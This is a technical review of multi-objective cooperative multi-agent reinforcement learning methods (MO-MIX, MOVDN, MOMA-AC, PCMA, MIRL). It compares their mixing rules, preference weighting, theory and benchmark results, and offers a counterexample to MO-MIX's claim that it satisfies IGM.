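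Neither method can represent every team problem. When both cars at the crossing receive the total reward, with weight 0.9 on progress, car 1 should wait if car 2 goes, and go if car 2 waits. A non-decreasing mixing function requires one of car 1's actions to be at least as good as the other in both cases, so it cannot fit the values of all four joint actions. It could still rank "car 1 goes, car 2 waits" highest and produce the right behavior from partly wrong estimates, but this isn't guaranteed. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that under IGM, the agents' own best actions give the truly best joint action if $Q^{tot}$ matches the true joint values precisely.

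### MO-MIX: a mixing track for each objective

*MO-MIX* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) extended QMIX to reward vectors. Each agent's network receives the agent's observation, its previous action and $\mathbf{w}$, whose two weights are repeated seven times to give 14 inputs. A recurrent layer summarizes the agent's history $\tau^i$, which partly makes up for its limited view. For every available action $a$, the network outputs a vector $\mathbf{Q}^i(\tau^i, a, \mathbf{w})$ with one entry per objective. The agent takes the action with the highest $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^i$, except when it explores at random during training.

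The mixing network has a separate track for each objective. With three agents and two objectives, one track combines the three agents' values for the first objective and the other combines their values for the second. Hypernetworks generate each track's parameters from the global state. The multipliers in each track are never negative, so a track's output cannot fall when an agent's value on that objective rises. The tracks' outputs together form the team's vector $\mathbf{Q}^{tot}$.

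Hu and colleagues train the whole model with a team version of the envelope update. The target is
$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}^{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}', \mathbf{a}^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (\mathbf{a}^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a},\ \mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}', \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{w}'),$$
where $\boldsymbol{\tau}'$ holds all agents' histories at the next step, $\mathbf{a}$ is a joint action, and $\mathbf{w}'$ ranges over a sample of preference vectors. Because $\mathbf{Q}^{tot}$ takes every agent's actions as input, relabeling old data with new weights remains valid, even though the other agents would have acted differently under those weights.

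The loss is the absolute difference between $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y}$ and $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{tot}$, a term that Yang and colleagues phased in gradually. Using it from the start only loosely constrains the individual entries of $\mathbf{Q}^{tot}$. At equal weights, an estimate that is 2 too high on one objective and 2 too low on the other has zero loss, but the envelope step may then evaluate it under other weights, where the errors no longer cancel.

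MO-MIX also samples preferences more often from parts of the front where it has found few solutions. Some trade-offs are much easier to learn than others. A walking robot that only has to save energy can stand still, but one that must also move fast needs long training and may end up learning an easier behavior instead. During training, the algorithm keeps a list of the undominated solutions found so far. It divides the possible directions of $\mathbf{w}$, from 0 to 90 degrees, into four equal sectors and draws more often from sectors with few solutions. It resets the list periodically so that old results do not skew the sampling. Without this steering, MO-MIX did worse on all four measures that Hu and colleagues used.

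### The 2023 results

Hu and colleagues first tested MO-MIX in a particle world, a simple two-dimensional simulation in which three agents patrol around three landmarks. One objective rewards closeness to the landmarks, which draws the agents toward the same place. The other rewards distance from the nearest teammate. In the second test, a StarCraft II battle, the objectives were to inflict damage and to avoid it.

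The baseline trains ordinary QMIX from scratch for each weight vector in turn. It was built because no deep-learning method for finding whole Pareto fronts in multi-agent problems was available to compare against.

| Task | Method | Total training | Hypervolume | Undominated solutions | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle world | MO-MIX | 75,000 episodes | 11,081 | 40.4 | 44 |
| | QMIX, 41 weight vectors | 1,025,000 episodes | 9,448 | 17 | 467 |
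| | QMIX, 101 weight vectors | 2,525,000 episodes | 9,792 | 21 | 236 |
| StarCraft | MO-MIX | 5 million steps | 7,372 | 18.4 | 204 |
| | QMIX, 41 weight vectors | 41 million steps | 6,227 | 10 | 1,510 |

MO-MIX reached a 17% higher hypervolume than the 41 QMIX teams in the particle world and an 18% higher one in StarCraft, with far less total training. It also found more solutions, partly because Hu and colleagues ran it at 81 weight vectors in the particle world. But adding more weight vectors helped QMIX little. Even 101 QMIX teams produced only 21 undominated solutions, because many runs had converged to the same easy solutions or to dominated ones.

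These figures show that a single conditioned team could beat a large collection of separately trained ones, though MO-MIX trails newer methods in hypervolume in comparisons from 2026.

### Why separate tracks can mislead an agent

Hu and colleagues claim that MO-MIX satisfies IGM for every $\mathbf{w}$, meaning that if each agent maximizes its own $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^i$, the resulting joint action maximizes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{tot}$. They derive this from the monotonicity of the mixing network, but it doesn't follow. Monotonicity ensures only that when an agent's value on one objective rises, the team's value on that objective doesn't fall. An agent maximizing a weighted sum may give up some of one objective for more of another, and the tracks can change the rate of that exchange, so a trade that raises the agent's weighted value can lower the team's.

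The following counterexample is original to this report. The weights are (0.5, 0.5), and an agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$ while its teammates' actions stay fixed. In the current state, the first track multiplies the agent's value by 10 and the second multiplies it by 1. Both multipliers are positive, so both tracks are monotone. The table omits the teammates' contribution because it is the same for both actions.

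| Action | Agent's Q-vector | Agent's weighted value | Vector after mixing | Team's weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (1, 2) | 1.5 | (10, 2) | 6 |
| $b$ | (2, 0.5) | 1.25 | (20, 0.5) | 10.25 |

The agent picks $a$, although the team's estimate strongly favors $b$. If track $k$ multiplies agent $i$'s value by $c_{ik}$, the agent should choose the action that maximizes $\sum_k w_k c_{ik} Q^i_k$, which in the example puts 10/11 of the weight on the first objective and 1/11 on the second. The agent cannot compute these weights by itself, because the multipliers depend on the global state, which it does not see when it acts.

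The claim does hold when all the weight is on one objective, because only one track matters and monotonicity is enough. It also holds whenever one action is better on every objective. The failures occur at intermediate weights, where actions involve a trade-off, and those are the cases where an operator would want adjustable weights.

A plain sum over agents avoids the problem. If $\mathbf{Q}^{tot} = \sum_i \mathbf{Q}^i$, then
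$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{tot} = \sum_i \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^i,$$
and each agent can maximize its own term without affecting the others. In the example, the agent and the team would both prefer $a$, by 1.5 to 1.25.

The error can also affect training. The target requires the best next joint action, and the usual shortcut is to let each agent pick its own best action. If MO-MIX takes this shortcut in the example, the target contains the value 6 instead of 10.25, and the team undervalues the situation.

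How often this happens in a trained MO-MIX team is unknown. The agents' Q-vectors have no fixed scale, since only the mixed result must match the team's return, so training could settle on multipliers that are nearly equal across objectives. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) offers some support for a similar argument. It removes QMIX's monotonicity constraint and proposes that nearly greedy exploration is enough to drive learning toward solutions that satisfy IGM. But this hypothesis concerns a single objective, and MO-MIX would need it to hold at every $\mathbf{w}$. With three agents and five actions each, a researcher could count the mismatches by comparing the agents' choices with all 125 joint actions at each weight vector.

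The counterexample does not appear to have been published. Wang and colleagues criticize MO-MIX for relying on "strong individual global max (IGM) assumptions". Their objection is that IGM is a demanding condition to rely on, whereas the counterexample shows that separate monotone tracks do not guarantee it.

### MOVDN: one multiplier for both objectives

MOVDN, another system from 2023, uses a mixing rule for which IGM does hold. Sun, Jin and colleagues designed it, in *Multi-Objective Order Dispatch for Urban Crowd Sensing with For-Hire Vehicles*, for a ride-hailing platform whose cars also collect data on things like traffic and air quality. Every two minutes, each idle car chooses a nearby order or stays idle. The first objective is revenue, the total price of the orders served, which draws cars to stations and business centers. The second is to collect measurements from the whole city.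 It sums the logarithm of the number of cars that pass through each cell of a city grid, so extra cars in a crowded cell add little.

Each car's network takes the car's observation, a possible action and the platform's $\mathbf{w}$, and outputs a vector with one value for revenue and one for sensing. The mixing network computes
$$\mathbf{Q}^{tot} = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbf{Q}^i(o_i, a_i, \mathbf{w}) + \mathbf{c}(s),$$
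where $o_i$ and $a_i$ are car $i$'s observation and action, $\lambda_i$ is a positive number and $\mathbf{c}(s)$ is a vector that depends on the city's state but not on the cars' actions. An attention mechanism computes $\lambda_i$ from the state and the cars' observations. The mechanism includes only the cars that are making a decision, so the number of cars can change from one step to the next.

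The same $\lambda_i$ multiplies both objectives, so the team's weighted value is $\sum_i \lambda_i (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^i)$ plus a term that no action affects. Each car maximizes this value by maximizing its own $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^i$. If the multiplier in the counterexample were 10 for both objectives, the two actions would be worth 15 and 12.5 to the team, and both the agent and the team would prefer $a$. Training can therefore safely use the shortcut, in which each car picks its best action for every sampled preference vector and the algorithm compares only the resulting joint actions.

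This guarantee requires a less flexible model. Suppose two idle cars could each drive to a cell that already has one car. Either alone would raise the sensing score by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, but both together would raise it by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, less than twice as much. A weighted sum whose multipliers do not depend on the actions cannot represent this overlap, so it must over- or underestimate some of the combinations.

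Sun and colleagues simulated 500 cars using real order records from Haikou, Chengdu and New York. Two of their baselines train each car independently on its own fares and an equal share of the sensing reward. Two others use MOVDN's mixing design, but one replaces the value vector with a single weighted number and the other uses an update that does not use estimates from other preferences. The table gives hypervolumes for the evening hours, in units of $10^8$, averaged over six runs.

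| Method | Haikou | Chengdu | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cars, ordinary update | 4.67 | 0.75 | 3.27 |
| Independent cars, envelope update | 5.08 | 0.77 | 3.26 |
| Mixing, one number instead of a vector | 5.05 | 0.79 | 3.80 |
| Mixing, ordinary update | 8.26 | 1.75 | 6.00 |
| MOVDN (mixing, envelope update) | 9.37 | 2.17 | 6.67 |

Training the cars as a team raised hypervolume more than the envelope update's borrowing across preferences did. Across all cities and times of day, MOVDN's hypervolume was 36 to 182% higher than with independent cars using the same envelope update, and 8 to 24% higher than with the same network using the ordinary update. The first gap combines the effects of the mixing network and the shared reward.

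The single-number version produced nearly the same outcome whatever the weights. Sun and colleagues explain this with an example in which two policies, each evaluated under its own weights, have the same weighted return. The training targets are then identical and don't distinguish the two weight vectors. The single-output network in Minecart also did poorly, unlike Momba's critic.

They also prove that the number of samples needed for each state and joint action does not depend on how many preference vectors the platform wants to cover. This is an advantage over separate training, but the number of joint actions still grows exponentially with the size of the fleet. The theorem also assumes a simulator that can start from any state, and a table of values instead of a neural network. It therefore gives no practical guarantee for 500 cars.

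The platform would test many weight vectors offline and record the revenue and sensing score of each. If it wanted as much sensing as possible with revenue above some minimum, it would look up the best entry and send those weights to the cars. The platform would not have to put a monetary value on a measurement, because it would choose among recorded outcomes and use $\mathbf{w}$ only to obtain the one it picked.

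### MOMA-AC: continuous actions

MO-MIX and MOVDN compare the values of a limited list of actions, which isn't possible when an action, such as the torque of a robot joint, can be any number in a range. *MOMA-AC* (Callaghan, Mason and Mannion, 2025) uses an actor-critic method instead. During training, one central critic receives all observations, all actions and $\mathbf{w}$, and predicts the team's return vector. The actors share most of one network, but each agent has a separate output section, or head. After training, each agent inputs its own observation and $\mathbf{w}$ and uses its own head.

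The method does not decompose the team's value. The update for agent $i$ adjusts its policy $\pi_i$ to increase the average of
$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}\big(\mathbf{o}, (\pi_i(o_i, \mathbf{w}),\, \mathbf{a}_{-i}),\, \mathbf{w}\big),$$
where $\mathbf{o}$ contains all agents' observations and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ contains the other agents' actions from the stored data. The agent learns directly from the team's weighted value, so the mismatch between its trade-off and the team's cannot arise. In the counterexample, a central critic would score the two actions at 6 and 10.25, and its gradient would push the agent toward $b$. The method depends on the accuracy of that critic, whose input grows with every additional agent.

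Callaghan and colleagues built two versions, MOMA-DDPG with one critic and MOMA-TD3 with two. MOMA-TD3 compares the weighted sums of the two critics' predicted vectors and trains on the whole vector with the lower sum. If the predictions are (4, 1) and (2, 2) and both weights are 0.5, the sums are 2.5 and 2, so it uses (2, 2). Taking the lower value of each entry would give (2, 1), a return that neither critic predicted.

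The test tasks divide the joints of a simulated robot among several agents. Each agent observes its own joints and those directly connected to them. The first baseline trains each agent independently on the shared reward, and the second trains a separate team jointly for each fixed weight vector. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner whose objectives are speed and low effort, the average utility over ten runs of 500,000 steps was as follows.

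| Method | 1 agent | 2 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOMA-TD3 | 1,589 | 1,967 | 1,638 |
| MOMA-DDPG | 1,157 | 724 | 108 |
| Independent agents | same as MOMA-TD3 | 1,095 | 576 |
| Separate team for each weight vector | 962 | 887 | 1,162 |

Central training became more important as the robot was split among more agents. With six agents, separately trained teams did twice as well as independent agents, even though only the independent agents had conditioned policies. The independent agents found about as many undominated solutions as MOMA-TD3 (21 against 20), but their hypervolume was a third lower, so the number of solutions is a poor measure of their quality.

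MOMA-DDPG's decline is consistent with an overoptimistic critic. On HalfCheetah, its critic overestimated future utility by about 12,000 on average, though with enormous variation, while MOMA-TD3's underestimated it by 38. On Hopper, a one-legged robot split among three agents, MOMA-DDPG scored higher than the pessimistic MOMA-TD3, averaging 767 to 447, but the difference was not statistically significant.

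The evidence on scaling to more agents is encouraging but limited. MOMA-TD3's scores did not change significantly between one agent and several on any of the three robots. However, its standard deviation on HalfCheetah was as high as 682, so a moderate decline could easily go undetected in ten runs. The robot also stayed the same size, with six agents dividing the six joints that one agent had controlled. MOVDN ran with far more agents, but Sun and colleagues kept the fleet at 500 and did not measure how performance changes with fleet size.

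### What a shared vector cannot do

One $\mathbf{w}$ sets the same exchange rate between objectives everywhere, but a city might give up more revenue for measurements near a hospital than for those in a park. MOVDN's reward includes an importance factor for every grid cell, but the platform must fix these factors before training. To make them adjustable afterward, it would have to treat each district's measurements as a separate objective.

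The same remedy is available for concerns that the reward vector leaves out. For example, total revenue does not show whether a few drivers collect most of the fares, so the platform could add equality of income as a third objective. Holders of the first view can answer many complaints this way, but the three systems have each been tested with only two objectives. Hu and colleagues expect that MO-MIX can handle more objectives with additional tracks, but acknowledge that they have not yet tested this. With a third objective at the same spacing, their grid of 81 preference vectors would grow to 3,321, and four sectors of a right angle would no longer cover the space.

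Identical weights also do not give agents a common interest when their rewards differ, as in the example of the two cars at 0.9. The first view is meant for teams with one owner, and Callaghan and colleagues leave agents with mixed motives to future work.

The most direct challenge to this view concerns teams that do share a reward. Wang and colleagues argue that agents with identical priorities may compete along the same dimensions of the reward. Xia and Herrmann argue, more mildly, that the team's preference fixes the overall trade-off but not what each member should contribute to it. They keep the operator's vector as the standard for the team and also let each agent learn its own.

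Defenders of a single vector can reply that agents with the same weights can still behave differently. MO-MIX has a network for each agent and MOMA-AC has a head for each, so one car can learn to go and the other to wait under the same $\mathbf{w}$. Sufficiently flexible agents can produce any joint behavior without individual preferences that they could produce with them. Individual preferences therefore can only make good joint behavior easier to learn, not raise the best return that the team can achieve under the operator's weights.

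## Second view: a learned preference for each member of a team

Some tasks require teammates to do different things. Suppose two robots must cover two landmarks, and each robot receives one guiding reward for being close to landmark 1 and another for being close to landmark 2. If both robots put most of their weight on landmark 1, both go there and landmark 2 stays empty. With equal weights, a robot on the straight line between the landmarks has no incentive to move to either one, because the sum of its distances to them is the same everywhere on that line. To go to different landmarks, the robots need different preference vectors, such as (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for the other.

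Wang and colleagues conclude that each agent should learn its own weights, and that those weights should be judged by the team's success. The claim that individual weights make such a split easier to learn needs testing.

### When specialists beat generalists

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) works out which team rewards favor a division of labor. In its model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner function turns the agents' efforts on a task into a task score, and an outer function combines the task scores into the team reward. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward a team can get when its members may divide their effort differently, minus the best reward it can get when they must all divide it the same way.

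In a simple example, two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks. A task's score is the largest effort that either agent puts into it, and the team reward is the lower of the two scores. Identical agents do best by splitting their effort equally, which earns 0.5. Two specialists, each working on a different task, earn 1, so the gain from specializing is 0.5. If a task's score is the average effort instead, specialists and generalists both earn 0.5 and the gain is zero. The gain is also zero if the team reward is the higher of the two maximum-effort scores, because identical agents can then earn 1 by working on the same task.

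In general, whether specialists do better than identical agents depends on the curvature of the inner function. A task score is strictly Schur-convex if it rises whenever the same total effort becomes more concentrated in a few agents. If every task score is strictly Schur-convex and the team reward rises with each score, specialists do better, unless the best teams of identical agents already put all their effort into a single task. If the scores are Schur-concave, meaning that concentrating effort never raises them, the gain from specialization is always zero.

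Covering landmarks rewards concentration, because one nearby robot is enough however far away the others are. The theory therefore supports different behavior in such tasks, but it doesn't show that the robots need different preferences. In simulated navigation, tag and football, Amir and colleagues found that the measured gain disappeared as the agents' observations became richer, because agents with identical networks could then behave differently. The two systems below, PCMA and MIRL, both give the shared policy network the identity of the agent it is controlling, so their agents could in principle divide the work without individual preference weights.

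### PCMA: a planner that chooses the weights

Preference Coordinated Multi-agent Policy Optimization (PCMA), which Wang and colleagues presented in June 2026, separates the team's goal from the objectives that the weights combine. All agents share a team reward, which is a single number and usually sparse, such as +1 for winning a battle. Each agent $i$ also receives its own vector of guiding rewards, which arrive more often and concern matters such as efficiency or risk. If $J_{\text{team}}$ is the expected return from the team reward and $\mathbf{J}_i$ the vector of expected returns from the guiding rewards, agent $i$ tries to maximize
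$$U_i = J_{\text{team}} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{J}_i.$$

The system works as follows:

1. A planner network reads the agent's local observation and outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws its preference vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ from that distribution. Parameters of (8, 2), for example, give draws that average (0.8, 0.2).
2. The actor receives the observation and $\mathbf{w}_i$, and chooses an action.
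3. During training, a central critic estimates the team advantage $A^{\text{team}}$, and a vector critic for each agent estimates the advantages $\mathbf{A}_i$ on its guiding objectives.
4. PPO adjusts the actor using $A^{\text{team}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{A}_i$, where $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the task.
5. PPO also adjusts the planner, treating the choice of $\mathbf{w}_i$ as if it were an action. The planner's signal is $A^{\text{team}}$ alone, plus a bonus for differences between the agents' preferences.

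The planner receives none of the guiding rewards, so it cannot improve its score by putting all the weight on the easiest objective. It has to find weights that lead the actor to behavior that helps the team.

The bonus in step 5 is proportional to the expected value of
$$D = \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\|\mathbf{w}_i-\mathbf{w}_j\|^2,$$
which measures how far apart the agents' preferences are. Two agents with fixed weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) have $D = 0.18$. The expected value also includes random variation. If two planners each chose between (1, 0) and (0, 1) by an independent coin toss, the expected $D$ would be 0.25, even though both robots would head for the same landmark half the time. Because the bonus rewards random differences as well as coordinated ones, the incentive to coordinate has to come from the team advantage.

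### The team-improvement theorem

The theoretical case for diversity concerns a single small training step. Each agent changes its policy parameters $\theta_i$ by $\alpha\nabla_{\theta_i}U_i$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The effect on the team depends on how well the gradient of each guiding objective lines up with the gradient of the team objective, which the following inner product measures:
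$$b_{ik} = \nabla_{\theta_i}J_{\text{team}}\cdot\nabla_{\theta_i}J_{ik}.$$
If $b_{ik}$ is positive, improving agent $i$ on objective $k$ also improves the team. The vector $\mathbf{b}_i$ collects these contributions for all of agent $i$'s objectives. To first order, the step changes the team's return by
$$\Delta J_{\text{team}} \approx \alpha\sum_i \|\nabla_{\theta_i}J_{\text{team}}\|^2 + \alpha\sum_i \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_i.$$

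The first sum is the direct effect of following the team reward and is never negative. The preferences affect only the second. To isolate the role of diversity, Wang and colleagues write each preference as the team average $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ plus a deviation $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_i$, and each contribution as $\bar{\mathbf{b}}$ plus $\tilde{\mathbf{b}}_i$. The deviations sum to zero, so the cross terms vanish:
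$$\sum_i \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_i = N\,\bar{\mathbf{w}}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{b}} + \sum_i \tilde{\mathbf{w}}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{b}}_i.$$

The theorem then assumes that each agent's preference and contribution deviate from their averages in broadly the same direction, so that $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{b}}_i \geq \kappa\|\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_i\|^2$ for some positive $\kappa$. Since $\sum_i\|\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_i\|^2 = ND$, the last sum is at least $\kappa N D$, and the guaranteed improvement grows with diversity.

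A small example, with numbers made up for this reference, shows how much depends on that assumption. Agent 1 helps the team only on the first objective and agent 2 only on the second, so $\mathbf{b}_1 = (1,0)$ and $\mathbf{b}_2 = (0,1)$.

| Agent 1's weights | Agent 2's weights | Diversity $D$ | Part from averages | Part from deviations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
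| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.18 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The first and last rows are equally diverse, but only the first helps the team more than equal weights do. The last row, which the assumption excludes, helps it less. Sometimes the best weights have no diversity. If both agents contributed only through the first objective, the best weights would be (1, 0) for both, for a total of 2. The weights in the first row would give a total of only 1.0.

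PCMA does not compute the contributions $\mathbf{b}_i$, so it cannot check during training whether the assumption holds. Its planners have to find the right assignment by trial and error. The theorem also assumes that each agent has its own parameters, but PCMA's agents share one actor network, so an update for one agent changes the behavior of all of them.

### Following a moving equilibrium

With a fixed preference profile, each agent maximizes its own $U_i$, so the agents are playing a game. When the planners change the profile, they change the game while the actors are still learning the previous one. Wang and colleagues address this problem with a result they call equilibrium tracking.

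They first use the implicit function theorem to show that, near a well-behaved local equilibrium, a small change in preferences moves the equilibrium only a little. They then assume that each policy update multiplies the distance to the current equilibrium by at most $\rho<1$, and that the equilibrium moves at most $C$ times as far as the preference profile does. If the profile changes by at most $\delta$ per update, the distance $e_t$ between the policies and the equilibrium satisfies
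$$e_{t+1} \leq \rho\,e_t + C\delta,$$
and in the long run it stays at or below $C\delta/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.9$, $C = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.2, and halving $\delta$ halves it.

This justifies training planners and actors together instead of solving a new game for every profile, as long as the planners change slowly. It does not imply that the equilibrium is good for the team, and the assumption that updates move toward the equilibrium is strong for agents that learn simultaneously. PCMA also draws new weights at every environment step, so the profile can change abruptly. Slow change is more plausible for the distributions that the planners output.

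### What PCMA gained

Wang and colleagues compared PCMA with three established methods: MADDPG, an actor-critic method with centralized training; IPPO, which trains each agent separately with PPO; and MAPPO, which adds a central critic to PPO. All three put equal, fixed weights on the guiding objectives. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Task | Measure | MADDPG | IPPO | MAPPO | PCMA |
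|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Spread | success rate | 0.38 (0.43) | 0.27 (0.38) | 0.80 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Safe Predator-Prey | success rate | 0.68 (0.06) | 0.60 (0.01) | 0.91 (0.05) | 0.96 (0.02) |
| Catch (drones) | success rate | 0.87 (0.12) | 0.24 (0.15) | 0.53 (0.37) | 0.94 (0.03) |
| Escort (drones) | average reward | 29.19 (0.80) | 27.74 (0.74) | 33.72 (0.63) | 34.27 (0.99) |
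| Walkers carrying a package | distance | 75.04 (21.28) | 6.69 (2.36) | 70.52 (21.08) | 93.64 (31.47) |
| StarCraft, 3m | success rate | 0.50 (0.37) | 0.83 (0.05) | 0.97 (0.05) | 0.97 (0.05) |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | success rate | 0.63 (0.45) | 0.93 (0.05) | 0.97 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| StarCraft, 8m | success rate | 0.23 (0.33) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.80 (0.16) | 0.87 (0.05) |

PCMA has the best or joint best average in every row, but most of its leads over the strongest competitor are no larger than the variation between seeds. The clear exception is its larger lead in Cooperative Spread, the task with two agents and two landmarks. The two agents' learned weights moved toward different landmarks in that task, as intended. In Safe Predator-Prey, one of the four predators came to favor the first prey and another the second, while the remaining two balanced pursuit and safety.

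Equal weights particularly handicap the baselines in Cooperative Spread. The guiding objectives there are the distances to the two landmarks, so equal weights give an agent no reason to prefer one point over another on the line segment between the landmarks. A stricter comparison would set different fixed weights for the agents by hand, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), to test whether learned weights perform better.

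The ablations come closer to isolating the planner's effect. One variant, RAND, draws each agent's weights at random. The other, SAME, gives every agent the average of the weights that the planners draw. From the learning curves on Cooperative Spread, Wang and colleagues conclude that the planner learns coordinated preferences and does more than add random variety. However, this task strongly favors giving each agent its own weights, because each objective corresponds to a place that one agent must occupy.

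Further ablations varied the coefficients on the diversity bonus and the guiding rewards. Diversity coefficients of 0.1 and 0.2 sped up early learning compared with no bonus, but 0.5 slowed it. Raising the guiding-reward coefficient to 0.5 made training unstable.

One experiment uses the paper's motivating case, vehicles at an intersection. In the driving simulator CARLA, up to ten vehicles follow fixed routes through a four-way intersection and learn only what speed to drive at. But the vehicles' preference vectors are assigned, so the experiment does not show whether planners would learn which vehicle should yield.

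### MIRL: weights that answer to the operator's trade-off

Meta-Gradient Informed Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MIRL; Xia and Herrmann, October 2026) keeps the operator's preference vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{team}}$ as the measure of success. Each agent also has its own vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ over the same objectives, but this vector affects only how that agent learns and acts.

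The first component of MIRL gives each agent a counterfactual credit for each objective, extending the single-objective method COMA. Agent $i$'s credit is the vector
$$\mathbf{A}_i = \mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o},\mathbf{a}) - \mathbb{E}_{a_i'\sim\pi_i}\big[\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{o},(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i}))\big],$$
where $\mathbf{Q}$ is the central critic's estimate of the team's return vector. The second term averages over the agent's own policy while the teammates' actions stay fixed. With continuous actions, MIRL approximates this average with eight sampled actions. At the crossing, if car 1's policy were to go half the time and car 2 waited, going would give car 1 a credit of (2.5, −0.5). Xia and Herrmann also test this component without individual preferences and call that version MO-COMA.

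The second component learns the weights that combine these credits. Each agent has a vector of unrestricted numbers $\boldsymbol{\eta}_i$, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to 1:
$$w_{ik} = \frac{e^{\eta_{ik}}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_{ij}}}.$$
Training then repeats four steps:

1. The agents act, and the critic computes their credit vectors.
2. The algorithm updates the shared actor, using $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{A}_i$ as agent $i$'s advantage.
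3. The agents act again with the updated actor, and the algorithm scores the new credit vectors with $\mathbf{w}_{\text{team}}$.
4. The algorithm changes each $\boldsymbol{\eta}_i$ in the direction that would have made the update in step 2 produce a better score in step 3.

Step 4 uses a meta-gradient, a derivative taken through a learning update. The weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ affect the score in step 3 only through the actor's new parameters, so the algorithm applies the chain rule from the score to those parameters and from the parameters back to $\boldsymbol{\eta}_i$.

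Let $c_{ik}$ be the rate at which the team's score would have risen if the actor update had put more weight on agent $i$'s credit for objective $k$. Rearranging the paper's formulas gives the derivative of the score with respect to $\eta_{ik}$ as
$$w_{ik}\Big(c_{ik} - \sum_j w_{ij}c_{ij}\Big).$$
An objective gains weight if it helped the team more than the agent's current mix of objectives did. With weights (0.5, 0.5) and $\mathbf{c}_i = (1, 0)$, the derivatives are 0.25 and −0.25, so weight shifts from the second objective to the first.

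Like PCMA's $b_{ik}$, the quantity $c_{ik}$ is an inner product of a team gradient and a gradient for one agent's objective. MIRL therefore uses experience to estimate the alignment that PCMA's theorem assumes. However, the estimate covers the effect of only one actor update, so it leaves out any benefit that a preference would produce only after many updates.

In the static version, MIRL-S, each agent learns a single preference vector, which shapes the actor's training but is not an input to the actor. In the dynamic version, MIRL-D, a controller network produces a new $\mathbf{w}_i$ at every step from the agent's memory of its observations. The actor receives this vector as input, so the agent can change its emphasis among objectives within an episode as the situation changes.

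### How much the learned preferences add

Xia and Herrmann tested MIRL on four tasks in a two-dimensional particle world. In Spread, three agents cover three landmarks without colliding. In Formation, three agents space themselves evenly on a circle, and in Line they do so between two landmarks. In Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's destination and has to communicate it. The objectives in every task are the original task reward and low energy use. In Reference, sending messages also counts as energy use.

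The most important comparison is between CTDE-PPO-Q, MO-COMA and MIRL. CTDE-PPO-Q is a PPO method whose central critic takes the joint action as input, and it weights the rewards by $\mathbf{w}_{\text{team}}$ from the start. MO-COMA adds credit for each objective, and MIRL adds learned preferences to MO-COMA. The table gives hypervolumes with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Task | CTDE-PPO-Q | MO-COMA | MIRL-S | MIRL-D | PPO-Q to MO-COMA | MO-COMA to MIRL-D |
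|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1,512 ± 19 | 1,570 ± 9 | 1,581 ± 30 | 1,595 ± 20 | +3.8% | +1.6% |
| Formation | 1,975 ± 40 | 2,179 ± 23 | 2,187 ± 8 | 2,196 ± 16 | +10.3% | +0.8% |
| Line | 1,697 ± 9 | 1,959 ± 26 | 1,957 ± 22 | 1,966 ± 24 | +15.4% | +0.4% |
| Reference | 2,413 ± 37 | 2,567 ± 22 | 2,587 ± 28 | 2,587 ± 28 | +6.4% | +0.8% |

Most of the improvement comes before any agent has its own preferences. Moving from CTDE-PPO-Q to MO-COMA raises hypervolume by about 4 to 15%, well beyond the variation between seeds. Learned preferences add about 0.4 to 1.6%, and the difference exceeds both methods' standard deviations only on Spread, where it is 24 and the standard deviations are 9 and 20. Three seeds are too few to establish a gain of that size. On Line, MIRL-S averaged slightly less than MO-COMA.

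The larger gain is not due entirely to credit assignment either. MO-COMA also has a recurrent actor, and its learning rate and training procedure differ from those of CTDE-PPO-Q. The comparison between MO-COMA and MIRL has fewer confounding differences because both versions of MIRL extend the same implementation.

Xia and Herrmann attribute the uneven benefit to the tasks: Spread requires agents to keep adjusting to one another, while Formation and Line have simpler, more stable demands that credit assignment alone can meet. The choice of objectives may also matter. Weights on task reward and energy can make one agent work harder than another but can't specify which landmark each agent should take. PCMA's version of Spread has one objective per landmark, so its weights can express the division of labor the task needs. That would explain why individual weights seem to help so much more in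 PCMA's results than in MIRL's, although the different baselines could explain part of the gap.

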